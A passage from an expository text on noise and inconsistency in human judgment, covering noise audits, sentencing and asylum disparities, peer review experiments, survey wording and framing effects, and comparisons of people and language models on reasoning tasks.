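Averaging one person's repeated estimates reduces only the last term. In the earlier example of the three loss adjusters, a second estimate by the same adjuster lowered the squared error by 1, while an estimate by a different adjuster lowered it by 8. Any number of repeat estimates by the same adjuster could have lowered it by at most 2.

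Vul and Pashler tested the idea in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for an unexpected second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. Averaging in an immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the gain from averaging in another person's guess, and waiting three weeks raised that to roughly a third. This is probably because people who answer again immediately still remember their first answer and repeat much of its error.

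*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed a much larger sample of 1.2 million guesses from prize competitions. It also found that averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, especially when time had passed between them, but that the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people.

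Experts cannot average yes-or-no decisions in this way, but they can check them. In the fingerprint retest, examiners saw 226 same-finger pairs that they had wrongly excluded seven months earlier, and they repeated the error on 68 of them (30%). Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated 19%. They calculate that checking every exclusion would reduce the rate of wrong exclusions from 8.8% to 2.7% if examiners rechecked their own work months later, and to 1.7% if a colleague did it without knowing the first result. A colleague's advantage is smaller here than in the guessing studies, which fits with the large share of occasion noise in fingerprint decisions. Replacing the first decisions with the second would have achieved little, because the examiners also made new errors at the retest.

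### Memory and changes over time

Experts who recognise a case may simply repeat their first answer, so repeat studies tend to overstate how consistent people are. Suppose experts repeat 90% of their decisions overall. If they recognised a tenth of the cases and always repeated themselves on those, they repeated about 89% of their decisions on the rest. If they recognised half, that figure falls to 80%. Grimstad and Jørgensen assumed that the month's delay and the many other tasks would prevent recognition.

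A long delay creates the opposite problem, because people may learn something or adopt a different standard in the meantime, and that change will show up as noise in the results. At the retest, the fingerprint examiners judged 886 of the 1,403 prints good enough to support a match, up from 860 the first time, which may reflect a slight change of standard.

In the original test by Ulery and colleagues, some examiners saw the same crime-scene print twice, typically a week apart. They changed 7.8% of their decisions about whether the print could support a match, compared with 10.3% after seven months. Fading memory or changing standards could explain the difference, but most of the inconsistency appeared within a week. The 7.8% figure may also be too low, since some examiners may have remembered a distinctive print from a week earlier.

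## Different experts who judge the same case

When several experts each judge the same case once, their answers differ partly because each expert's judgment varies from day to day and partly because the experts differ from one another. A noise audit measures both together as system noise. This total is what matters to a client or a defendant, who usually gets one judgment from whichever expert is available.

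### How to run a noise audit

Kahneman and colleagues ran audits at two financial services firms. Managers wrote several realistic case files. About 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other then spent roughly half a day setting a dollar amount for each of two to four cases, as they would in their normal work. Everyone took part on the same day so that details could not leak, and the organisers did not say they were studying reliability.

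The researchers scored each case by taking every pair of employees and dividing the difference between their figures by the pair's average. For example, quotes of $200 and $400 differ by $200 and average $300, so the gap is 67%. Averaged over all pairs and cases, the gap was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Executives had expected 5% to 10%. Experience made little difference, since professionals with at least five years in the job still differed by 46% and 62%.

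Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book describes a similar audit at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book in strategy+business, gives the median difference as 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters setting payouts for identical claims. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation they would expect in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%. If the difference is measured against the average of the two quotes, 55% means the higher quote is about 76% above the lower one, and 10% means it is about 11% above.

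One senior executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both customers lost through high quotes and losses on policies priced too low. The measured gaps between experts are firmer evidence than one person's estimate, but they depend on which cases the managers chose. The two financial firms used only ten cases between them, and the average gap for a single case ranged from 34% to 70%.

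Kahneman and colleagues explain that firms overlook differences this large because experienced professionals trust their own judgment and respect their coworkers, so they assume their coworkers would agree with them. One firm discovered the disagreement only when a customer accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices and received very different quotes.

### A sentencing exam in Poland

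The 1981 survey of American court judges used short descriptions of imaginary offenders. The criminologist Andrzej Uhl doubts that busy court judges pay much attention to such exercises. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, he calls their answers "cheap talk" because they have no consequences for anyone. In such a survey, carelessness could look like real inconsistency.

Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided the problem by using an existing exam. Their study, *Noise in judicial decision-making*, appeared in *Criminology* in December 2025 and covers 232 candidates for judicial office in Poland. Each candidate had 390 minutes to read the same court file of more than 100 pages, pass sentence and justify the decision at length. The results affected the candidates' careers, so they had good reason to read the file carefully. All of them were early in their careers, so differences in experience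 are unlikely to explain their disagreements.

Of the candidates, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% prison and 5% a fine. On these figures, two candidates picked at random would choose different kinds of punishment about 61% of the time. Candidates who chose the same kind often differed on how severe it should be. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest.

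The 1981 survey did not settle whether court judges would agree more if they had more information. The people who took the Polish exam had a full court file and still clearly disagreed. It is unknown whether the full file reduced their disagreement, because nobody sentenced a shortened version of the same case.

The candidates were not yet court judges, and experience as judges might have taught them the usual sentence for such a crime. They were also writing for examiners, not sentencing a real defendant. Because they all sentenced the same offender, the study cannot show whether a harsh candidate was harsh in general or only on this case.

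### When chance picks the court judge

Studying sentences from real court cases avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but no two real cases are identical. Researchers can partly solve this where courts assign cases to judges at random. Given enough cases, each judge should receive a similar mix of crimes and defendants. If one judge's typical sentence is then much longer than another's, differences between their cases are unlikely to be the reason.

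The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, used this method to compare 873 American federal court judges, who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* gives the gap between the highest and lowest median prison sentence in each of 159 courthouses. The gap was 16 months or more in half of them. Seven courthouses had no gap, and five had a gap of more than five years. Among the 23 judges in Philadelphia, median sentences ranged from no prison time to 64 months.

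Chance accounts for some of these gaps. TRAC included court judges with as few as 50 defendants, and a median based on 50 sentences depends partly on which cases the court judge happened to get. The gap between the highest and lowest median also tends to be wider in courthouses with more court judges. TRAC warns that assignment is not always random, because semi-retired court judges may take on specialised work. If certain prosecutors usually appear before certain court judges, the prosecutors' influence could also be mistaken for the court judge's.

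Averages also miss much of the disagreement about individual cases. Suppose one court judge allows 10% of appeals and another allows 20%. If both heard the same 100 appeals, they would disagree about at least 10, or up to 30 if they allowed none of the same appeals. Random assignment is therefore good at revealing level noise, but pattern noise can stay hidden even in a courthouse where every judge has the same median.

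*Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, suggests that the hidden part of disagreement can be large. The appeals go through several stages of decision, which made it possible to calculate a minimum for how often decision-makers disagree. The minimum was 17% of appeals, compared with about 7% by existing methods. This is a lot, given that only 14% of appeals succeed.

Courts where several judges vote on the same case provide more direct evidence. Henrik Sigstad studied more than 2,900 such cases from five legal settings, including the US Supreme Court and an appeal court in São Paulo. A judge who was stricter than a colleague on average was not stricter in every case. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) nevertheless presents his results as support for using random assignment to evaluate legal and social policy. These exceptions undermine that use only if they distort the estimates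 too much.

The widest gaps are in American asylum decisions. *Asylum* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated how much a typical applicant's chance of success would vary between immigration judges. It varied by 47 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative, and by 57 points for people who first claimed asylum in immigration court. GAO adjusted for factors such as whether the applicant had dependants, but could not adjust for the merits of each claim, because the records did not include them.

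Random assignment within a single court should make the merits of judges' cases similar on average. In the San Francisco immigration court, TRAC (2024) found that one judge had denied 1.3% of asylum claims and another 91.6%. If they had decided the same cases, they would have disagreed about at least 90% of them. But their cases may have differed, and denial rates can vary widely between groups of applicants. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports a denial rate of 93% for Guatemalans whose best language was Kekchi, compared with 57% for those who spoke Mam. The 90-point gap between the judges is too large to dismiss, but without a check of the two caseloads, it does not reliably measure how much the judges themselves differed.

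### Two committees for one research paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had independent committees assess the same papers. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

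The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers that a second committee existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. That figure counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers raises the rate to 27%.

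In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This is consistent with the 23% disagreement rate across all papers, because the committees accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers and most of their agreement was about rejections. If they had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of papers. Comparing the 23% with this chance rate gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

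Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance in reviewers' scores, much as the 1981 survey did for sentences. About 46% came from reviewers agreeing that some papers were better than others, and 9% from some reviewers being more generous than others. The remaining 45% or so came from reviewers' individual opinions of particular papers. This is pattern noise, including any occasion noise, and it was five times as large as squared level noise, which supports the general ranking that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein proposed. A study that compared only reviewers' average scores, as TRAC compared court judges' medians, would have missed most of the disagreement.

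The true share of individual opinion may be even larger. The reliability formula given earlier implies that if reviewers had judged independently, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.75, after removing differences in generosity. The correlation between the two committees was only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved towards each other's scores, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they were.

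### When disagreement is not a mistake

In medical diagnosis, unlike in sentencing and peer review, the right answer often becomes known. Strategy+business, citing the 2021 book, reports that radiologists miss anywhere from zero to more than 50% of breast cancers on mammograms, depending on the radiologist. If the best and worst had read the same scans, they would have disagreed about at least half of the cancers, and the one who saw no cancer would have been wrong each time. We can infer little from these extremes about a typical pair of radiologists. A radiologist can also miss fewer cancers by calling more scans suspicious, but this also causes more false alarms.

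Other questions may have several good answers. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that this can be true of the questions given to annotators, who label texts and images for training and testing models. In one of her examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the answer "I'm just mad at my agent". One annotator may reasonably take this as a yes and another as a no. Plank calls such plausible differences human label variation, a term that excludes errors such as slips of attention. The differences can arise because a text is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people really disagree or more than one label is correct.

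Developers usually keep only the majority's label or discard the items that annotators disagree about. Plank objects that a model trained and tested on those labels learns a single reading where several are defensible. She cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and evidence that training only on items with high agreement can make a model perform worse. She accepts that one correct label makes sense when people largely agree, as they do about whether a picture contains a bird.

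A court has to impose a single sentence, even though a dataset can keep every annotator's answer. If two years and four years in prison are both defensible for a crime, a defendant who gets four because of which judge was assigned has still lost two years to chance. A writer on the Marquette University Law School faculty blog objects for this reason that random assignment to one judge instead of another "should not govern the punishment". A patient whose treatment depends on which doctor is on duty has a similar complaint, even if each doctor could defend the decision.

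Samaha's *Randomization in adjudication* points out that court judges can face professional sanctions for deciding a case by lot, although courts routinely use lotteries to choose which judge hears it. Samaha accepts that these lotteries make outcomes partly random, but defends them because the best judges are scarce and a lottery gives everyone a fair chance of getting one. Lotteries also roughly respect the politics of judicial appointments and let researchers study how judges behave. These are good reasons for assigning cases by lottery while judges differ, but they do not show that the differences are acceptable.

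Plank and the critics of sentencing by lot can both be right, because she asks whether an answer is mistaken and they ask whether someone's treatment should depend on who gave the answer. Disagreement between court judges can therefore be unwanted, and so count as noise, even when no individual sentence is mistaken.

### How to tell error from legitimate variation

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, distinguishes these three concepts. Court judges are inconsistent if they would decide the same case differently. The law is indeterminate if it does not settle the case, and a decision is an error if it is legally wrong. How much we can infer about error from inconsistency depends on how often the law is indeterminate. If two court judges disagree about 17% of appeals and each appeal has one right answer, then one of them is wrong in every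 disagreement, and their average error rate is at least 8.5%. If the law permits either result in all of those appeals, neither judge has necessarily made an error.

Showing each side the other's reasons can help separate these possibilities. After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the senior reviewers responsible for papers with split decisions could read the other committee's reviews. They gave feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they said the other committee was right. The clearest errors were cases where only one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. But Beygelzimer and colleagues note that people are slow to change an opinion once they form it, so standing by a decision is weak evidence that it was right.

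Giving the same judge the same case again later also helps. If a court judge gives a two-year sentence in March and a four-year sentence in September on the same facts, the difference is hard to defend on principle. A stable difference between court judges may equally reflect a considered view or a lasting prejudice.

Researchers can also ask people whether they would accept any other answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) is about rating tasks in which more than one rating may be correct. If one annotator chooses 3 and another chooses 4, but both would accept either rating, their opinions don't conflict.

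Showing that the case itself is ambiguous is harder, because disagreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators judge pairs of replies written by a language model. The annotators rated each reply separately and, at another time, chose the better of the two. The same two people did both tasks for each pair. How much they disagreed about a pair in one task had a correlation of only 0.2 with how much they disagreed about it in the other. This suggests that few pairs were ambiguous in both tasks. But two people are too few to measure ambiguity well, so the low correlation may partly reflect chance.

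Later outcomes are the best test of experts' judgments when they exist and measure what the judges were trying to assess. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations among accepted papers and a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers, which suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result makes it harder to assume that closer agreement would have produced better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that if some errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no particular kind of paper is always rejected.

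## Survey experiments on question wording and order

Noise audits leave out the effect of a question's wording. Survey researchers measure it with a split ballot, which gives random halves of a sample different versions of one question. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

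Donald Rugg published the best-known example in 1941. He asked half of a sample of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first group would not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them.

A split ballot measures a shift in a population's answers, but it can't show how many people would change their own answers, because each person sees only one version. If everyone in Rugg's survey had answered both questions, at least 21% would have contradicted themselves, which is the gap between the two results. As many as 71% could have done so, if 46% had said no to both allowing and forbidding the speeches and another 25% had said yes to both. Contradictions in opposite directions cancel out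 in the totals. Occasion noise affects both halves alike, so it doesn't create a gap between them.

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to find out who changes their answers. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) questioned 325 people on 12 sets of issues. They predicted that people would repeat an answer if asked the same question again immediately, but that the answer would become uncertain if a question on a related issue came in between. They report that the results support the prediction. A drawback of this design, as in the repeat studies of experts, is that people may remember their earlier answers.

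When everyone in a survey gets the same wording, any effect of that wording is a bias. The effect becomes noise when different people get different wordings and somebody treats their answers as comparable.

Later experiments have often found the same asymmetry between forbidding and not allowing. In the American General Social Survey in 1989, 19% of respondents said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. In New Zealand the same year, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches that promote racism, but 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. In the 1989 American survey, however, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, calls double-digit differences the exception, so Rugg's result is a poor guide to the usual effect of rewording a question.

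### The order of questions

Earlier questions can also change the answers to later ones. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* reports that half the sample was asked about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. When each man was asked about first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When each was asked about second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3.

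With about 500 people in each half, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 6 points about one time in 20, so shifts of 7 and 8 points are barely large enough to be convincing. Ratings moved more between polls than between question orders. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) notes that by early October only 47% called Gore honest, compared with 56% for Clinton.

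In their 1981 book on survey questions, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser called it a consistency effect when answers about two subjects move closer together like this, and a contrast effect when they move apart. In 2002 David Moore, who reported the Clinton and Gore experiment, added two more patterns. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) explains that the patterns differ in whether the share of "yes" answers to each question rises or falls when the other question comes first. Both shares rise in an additive effect, and both fall in a subtractive one.

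The direction of a question-order effect is sometimes easy to understand. In a December 2008 poll that *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88% among people who had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance. CBS News describes a less obvious case, in which people who have just accepted abortion in specific circumstances are less willing to approve of it in general. They may take the general question to be about the remaining cases.

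### The order and choice of answers

The order of the answer options also affects responses. People tend to favour options near the top of a written list, but the last option when an interviewer reads the list aloud. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) combined 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys and found this preference for the last option. The effect was strongest for questions that were hard to understand, especially among the least educated respondents.

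*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects findings like these from earlier research on people, then tests models on the same changes. One finding concerns scales with a middle option, such as keeping the army about the same size. If the survey drops the middle option, people who would have chosen it tend to move to the mildest answer on either side. If the survey keeps it and adds "don't know", some people without a view choose the middle option and others choose "don't know".

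Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a middle option. Some people who choose it hold a moderate view, but others, according to the polling blog Mystery Pollster, may use it as an "easy out" to avoid thinking hard. Adding or removing an option changes a question more than rewording it does. Someone who wants the army to stay the same size has to answer differently if that option is missing, so the change in their answer isn't inconsistency.

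### Lives saved and lives lost

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, now described as 400 people dying.

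Question wording can affect doctors' answers too. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would live. With surgery, 90 would survive the first weeks, 68 the first year and 34 five years. With radiation, all 100 would survive the treatment and 22 would be alive after five years. Other participants read how many would die, including 10 soon after surgery and none during radiation treatment.

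In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report results for more than 550 of the participants. Among them, 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

More recent research confirms the framing effect in the disease problem but finds it smaller. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites an analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 41% when they were described as lives lost, a gap of 22 points compared with the original 50. Another study varied the stakes, numbers and layout of the problem and found an average gap of about 26 points. Publication bias, where journals publish mostly positive results, doesn't seem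 to explain these figures. Steiger and Kühberger corrected for it in 2018 and estimated a larger effect than an uncorrected estimate from 1998.

The largest single test is *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021), which analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, collected during the pandemic's first months. It found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations. An earlier project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples had found about 0.60, which Kühberger translates into a rise from 36% to 64%. The pandemic may have made people more sensitive to the framing, since the effect was larger among those who were more worried about the virus. The effect also varied by country. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, and nearly three quarters of them were women, so the survey is better evidence that the effect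 is widespread than of its exact size in any population.

All these choices were hypothetical. Kühberger and colleagues also found the effect in gambles with real payoffs, but only when the sums were fairly large. With small sums, people took the risk under either description.

### Why answers shift

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters slightly less than the one before. In one version of the formula, the value of saving *x* lives is *x* raised to the power 0.88. A one-third chance of saving 600 people is then worth about 12% less than saving 200 for certain. When the same formula applies to deaths, a two-thirds chance of losing 600 people is about 5% less bad than losing 400 for certain, so the preference reverses. This calculation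 leaves out the full theory's adjustment of the probabilities.

The theory does not easily explain the results of some simple variations. It assigns no value to an outcome of zero, so omitting the two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved from the description of the risky option should make no difference. In experiments that Kühberger describes, this omission made the framing effect disappear, and so did completing the certain option to read "200 people saved and 400 people not saved". Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on which outcomes the problem mentions.

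A different explanation, satisficing, better fits the effects of answer order. People who satisfice settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one. People reading a list may accept the first reasonable option, while people listening to an interviewer remember the last one most easily. Holbrook and colleagues found larger order effects in harder questions and in those that came after many others, as one would expect if people were saving effort.

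People may also have no settled opinion and construct one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Palmer and Duch, in *Do Surveys Provide Representative or Whimsical Assessments of the Economy*, call such answers "top of the head". They expected Hungarians to give steadier answers about the economy than people in richer, more stable countries, because economic conditions in Hungary gave them a reason to pay attention. Such on-the-spot construction explains why a question about Bush would change a later answer about the country. It also fits earlier findings that people who are confident in their opinions are less affected by wording. If this account is right, wording effects and occasion noise partly share a cause, since what comes to mind also varies from day to day.

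The remaining explanation is that people draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of words. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that speakers tend to describe something by whichever property is greater than they expected. A cup is "half full" to somebody who expected it to be empty. By the same reasoning, "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is a good result. Rugg explained his finding in a similar way, saying that "forbid" makes the "implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). Frankovic adds that "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission.

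### Whether the versions ask the same thing

If a choice of words carries information, two versions of a question may not be equivalent, and people who answer them differently may be responding sensibly. Kühberger concludes that framing effects show how well people adapt to communication and are not proof of irrationality.

Sher and McKenzie treat two descriptions as fully equivalent only if they provide identical evidence, which would require something like a speaker who picks between them at random. A split ballot does pick the wording at random, but the respondents don't know this. They may reasonably assume, as they would in ordinary conversation, that the researcher had a reason for writing "forbid", and they can be wrong.

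Tversky and Kahneman use a more practical standard, counting two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. Researchers can check this by showing people both versions. Most people would probably accept that 90 survivors out of 100 and 10 deaths out of 100 are the same result. The two versions of Rugg's question are less clearly equivalent, because someone might want the government to withhold approval of a speech without banning it.

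Conversational inference also can't justify every shift. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 150 people made two choices together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss. This is a mistake, because the opposite combination has the same probabilities and leaves people $10 better off whatever happens. When the researchers added up the amounts in each combination for another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

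Starlings show something like a framing effect. Marsh and Kacelnik trained some birds to expect one pellet of food and others to expect seven, then offered them a choice between four pellets for certain and an equal chance of two or six. The birds' choices depended on what they had learned to expect, much as people's depend on whether an outcome sounds like a gain or a loss. The birds could not have been reading meaning into a researcher's words, so reference points must affect choices on their own. However, the training changed the birds' experience, not just the description of the options as in the disease problem.

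Some shifts in answers are therefore errors, but others may not be. A shift is clear evidence of a mistake when one answer is worse on any reasonable interpretation, as in the paired gambles. The difference in how people respond to forbidding something and not allowing it is much weaker evidence.

### Changes that leave people unmoved

Many rewordings make little or no difference. When CBS News and The New York Times tested different versions of candidates' names, such as "Hillary Clinton" and "Hillary Rodham Clinton", the results did not change. Health campaigns can describe the benefits of doing something or the harm of not doing it, but Kühberger reports that the choice has very little effect on people, if any.

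The effect of question wording can also fade. Early in the Iraq war, more Americans said it was worth the cost when the question mentioned removing Saddam Hussein from power than when it mentioned only the result of the war. In later polls the difference was small or absent.

Experiments with small samples can find no difference even when a real effect exists. A split ballot needs about 4,800 people in each half to reduce the margin of error on a difference to 2 percentage points. Even a precise result of zero doesn't show that nobody would have changed their answer. Surprising results are also more likely to be published. According to Frankovic, Rugg's experiment became a journal article because the two questions turned out not to be mirror images.

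These limits matter for comparisons with models because those comparisons often involve milder changes than the classic survey experiments did. Researchers tend to run split ballots on wordings they suspect will matter, so they have less evidence about harmless paraphrases, such as replacing "correct" with "accurate".

The evidence on spelling mistakes is even less direct. Tjuatja and colleagues tested models with three kinds of misspelling, including words with every letter except the first and last out of order. They assumed, based on earlier research, that such mistakes do not affect people, and did not give the misspelled questions to human respondents. Most people can probably read "sluhod" as "should", but a page of such words takes effort, and tired or confused respondents are the most likely to settle for an easy answer.

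## How rewording a problem changes the accuracy of people and models

In many experiments, people solve a problem in one form but fail when the same problem is presented in another. Because these problems have a correct answer, researchers can count the errors that each wording produces. With survey questions, they often cannot tell whether someone who answers two wordings differently has made a mistake.

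### Equivalent problems that people find harder or easier

Peter Wason devised the best-known example in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but many also choose 3, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

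In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982), Griggs and Cox gave students in Florida a familiar version of the task. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved an abstract version. The two versions are not perfectly equivalent, because someone looking for underage drinkers takes the rule for granted, while someone turning over lettered cards has to find out whether the rule is true.

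Probability problems show a similar gap even when the story stays the same. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her mammogram is positive. One version said that 1% of the women screened have cancer, that 80% of women with cancer test positive, and that 9.6% of women without it do too. The solution is

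(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. The other version used natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single group. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The answer is now simply 8 out of 103, which is again about 8%. Across 15 problems of this kind, people reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs combined many such studies in 2017 and found lower rates, 4% and 24%, but still a large gap.

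Problems with the same structure but different cover stories are called isomorphs. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) studied isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In some versions, monsters passed globes or changed the globes' sizes, under rules that matched the original puzzle's move for move. The hardest version took people 16 times as long on average as the easiest. The researchers concluded that until people had practised the unfamiliar rules, they had too little memory left to plan ahead.

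Wording also affects young children's accuracy in arithmetic. In 1983 Hudson showed children a picture of five birds and three worms. Among first-grade pupils, 64% answered correctly when he asked how many more birds than worms there were, and 100% did when he asked how many birds would not get a worm. Among nursery school children, the figures were 17% and 83%.

These changes affect people for different reasons. Natural frequencies remove a calculation, the question about birds without worms avoids a difficult phrase, and the monster problems strain memory. A model without the same weakness might not be affected, so results from people do not predict which rewordings will change a model's accuracy.

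### Logic problems with believable and unbelievable content

A content effect is a difference in accuracy that depends on what a problem is about rather than on its logical structure. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for such effects in five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. They later gave the same newly written problems to 985 people, most of whom answered one question of each type.

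One type of problem asked whether an argument was valid. For example, suppose that all students read and that some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be other people. People often accept this argument because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument with the same structure if its conclusion is that some students are professors. People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. On much simpler inferences, such as which of two things is smaller if the other is bigger, the researchers detected no effect of believability on accuracy for people or models.

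They also tested Wason's puzzle. Everyone had to pick exactly two of the four cards, so a guess would be right one time in six. People did no better than chance overall, even after the researchers offered some of them a bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary or used nonsense words. The models generally did better than people and tended to do better with realistic rules, although that improvement was statistically uncertain for two of them. The PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well with nonsense words as with realistic rules. The nonsense version may have been easier in another way, since its cards stated directly whether something had more or less of an invented quality.

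Later work suggests that misleading meanings still cause errors. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how well models follow the formal rules of games over several moves. Renaming the terms in the rules reduced accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell most when the new names were ordinary dictionary words, probably because their usual meanings conflicted with the rules, and least when they were random strings of characters.

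### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

Some rewordings have hurt models much more than people. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, most people say that *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or outperformed students on many such puzzles. Critics suspected that the model relied on similar puzzles in its training text. To test this, Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), gave people and GPT-3 puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, which the model was unlikely to have seen. This kind of test is called counterfactual because it keeps the reasoning the same but changes an assumption that normally holds, in this case the order of the letters.

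*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) extended the test to 263 people and three GPT models, using scrambled alphabets and invented alphabets of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On puzzles with one further complication, such as a longer string, people's accuracy also dropped substantially when the alphabet consisted of symbols. People solved 36% of these harder puzzles overall, GPT-3 33% and GPT-4 27%.

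Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested adults, four models and children aged seven to nine on five simple puzzles in each of three alphabets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

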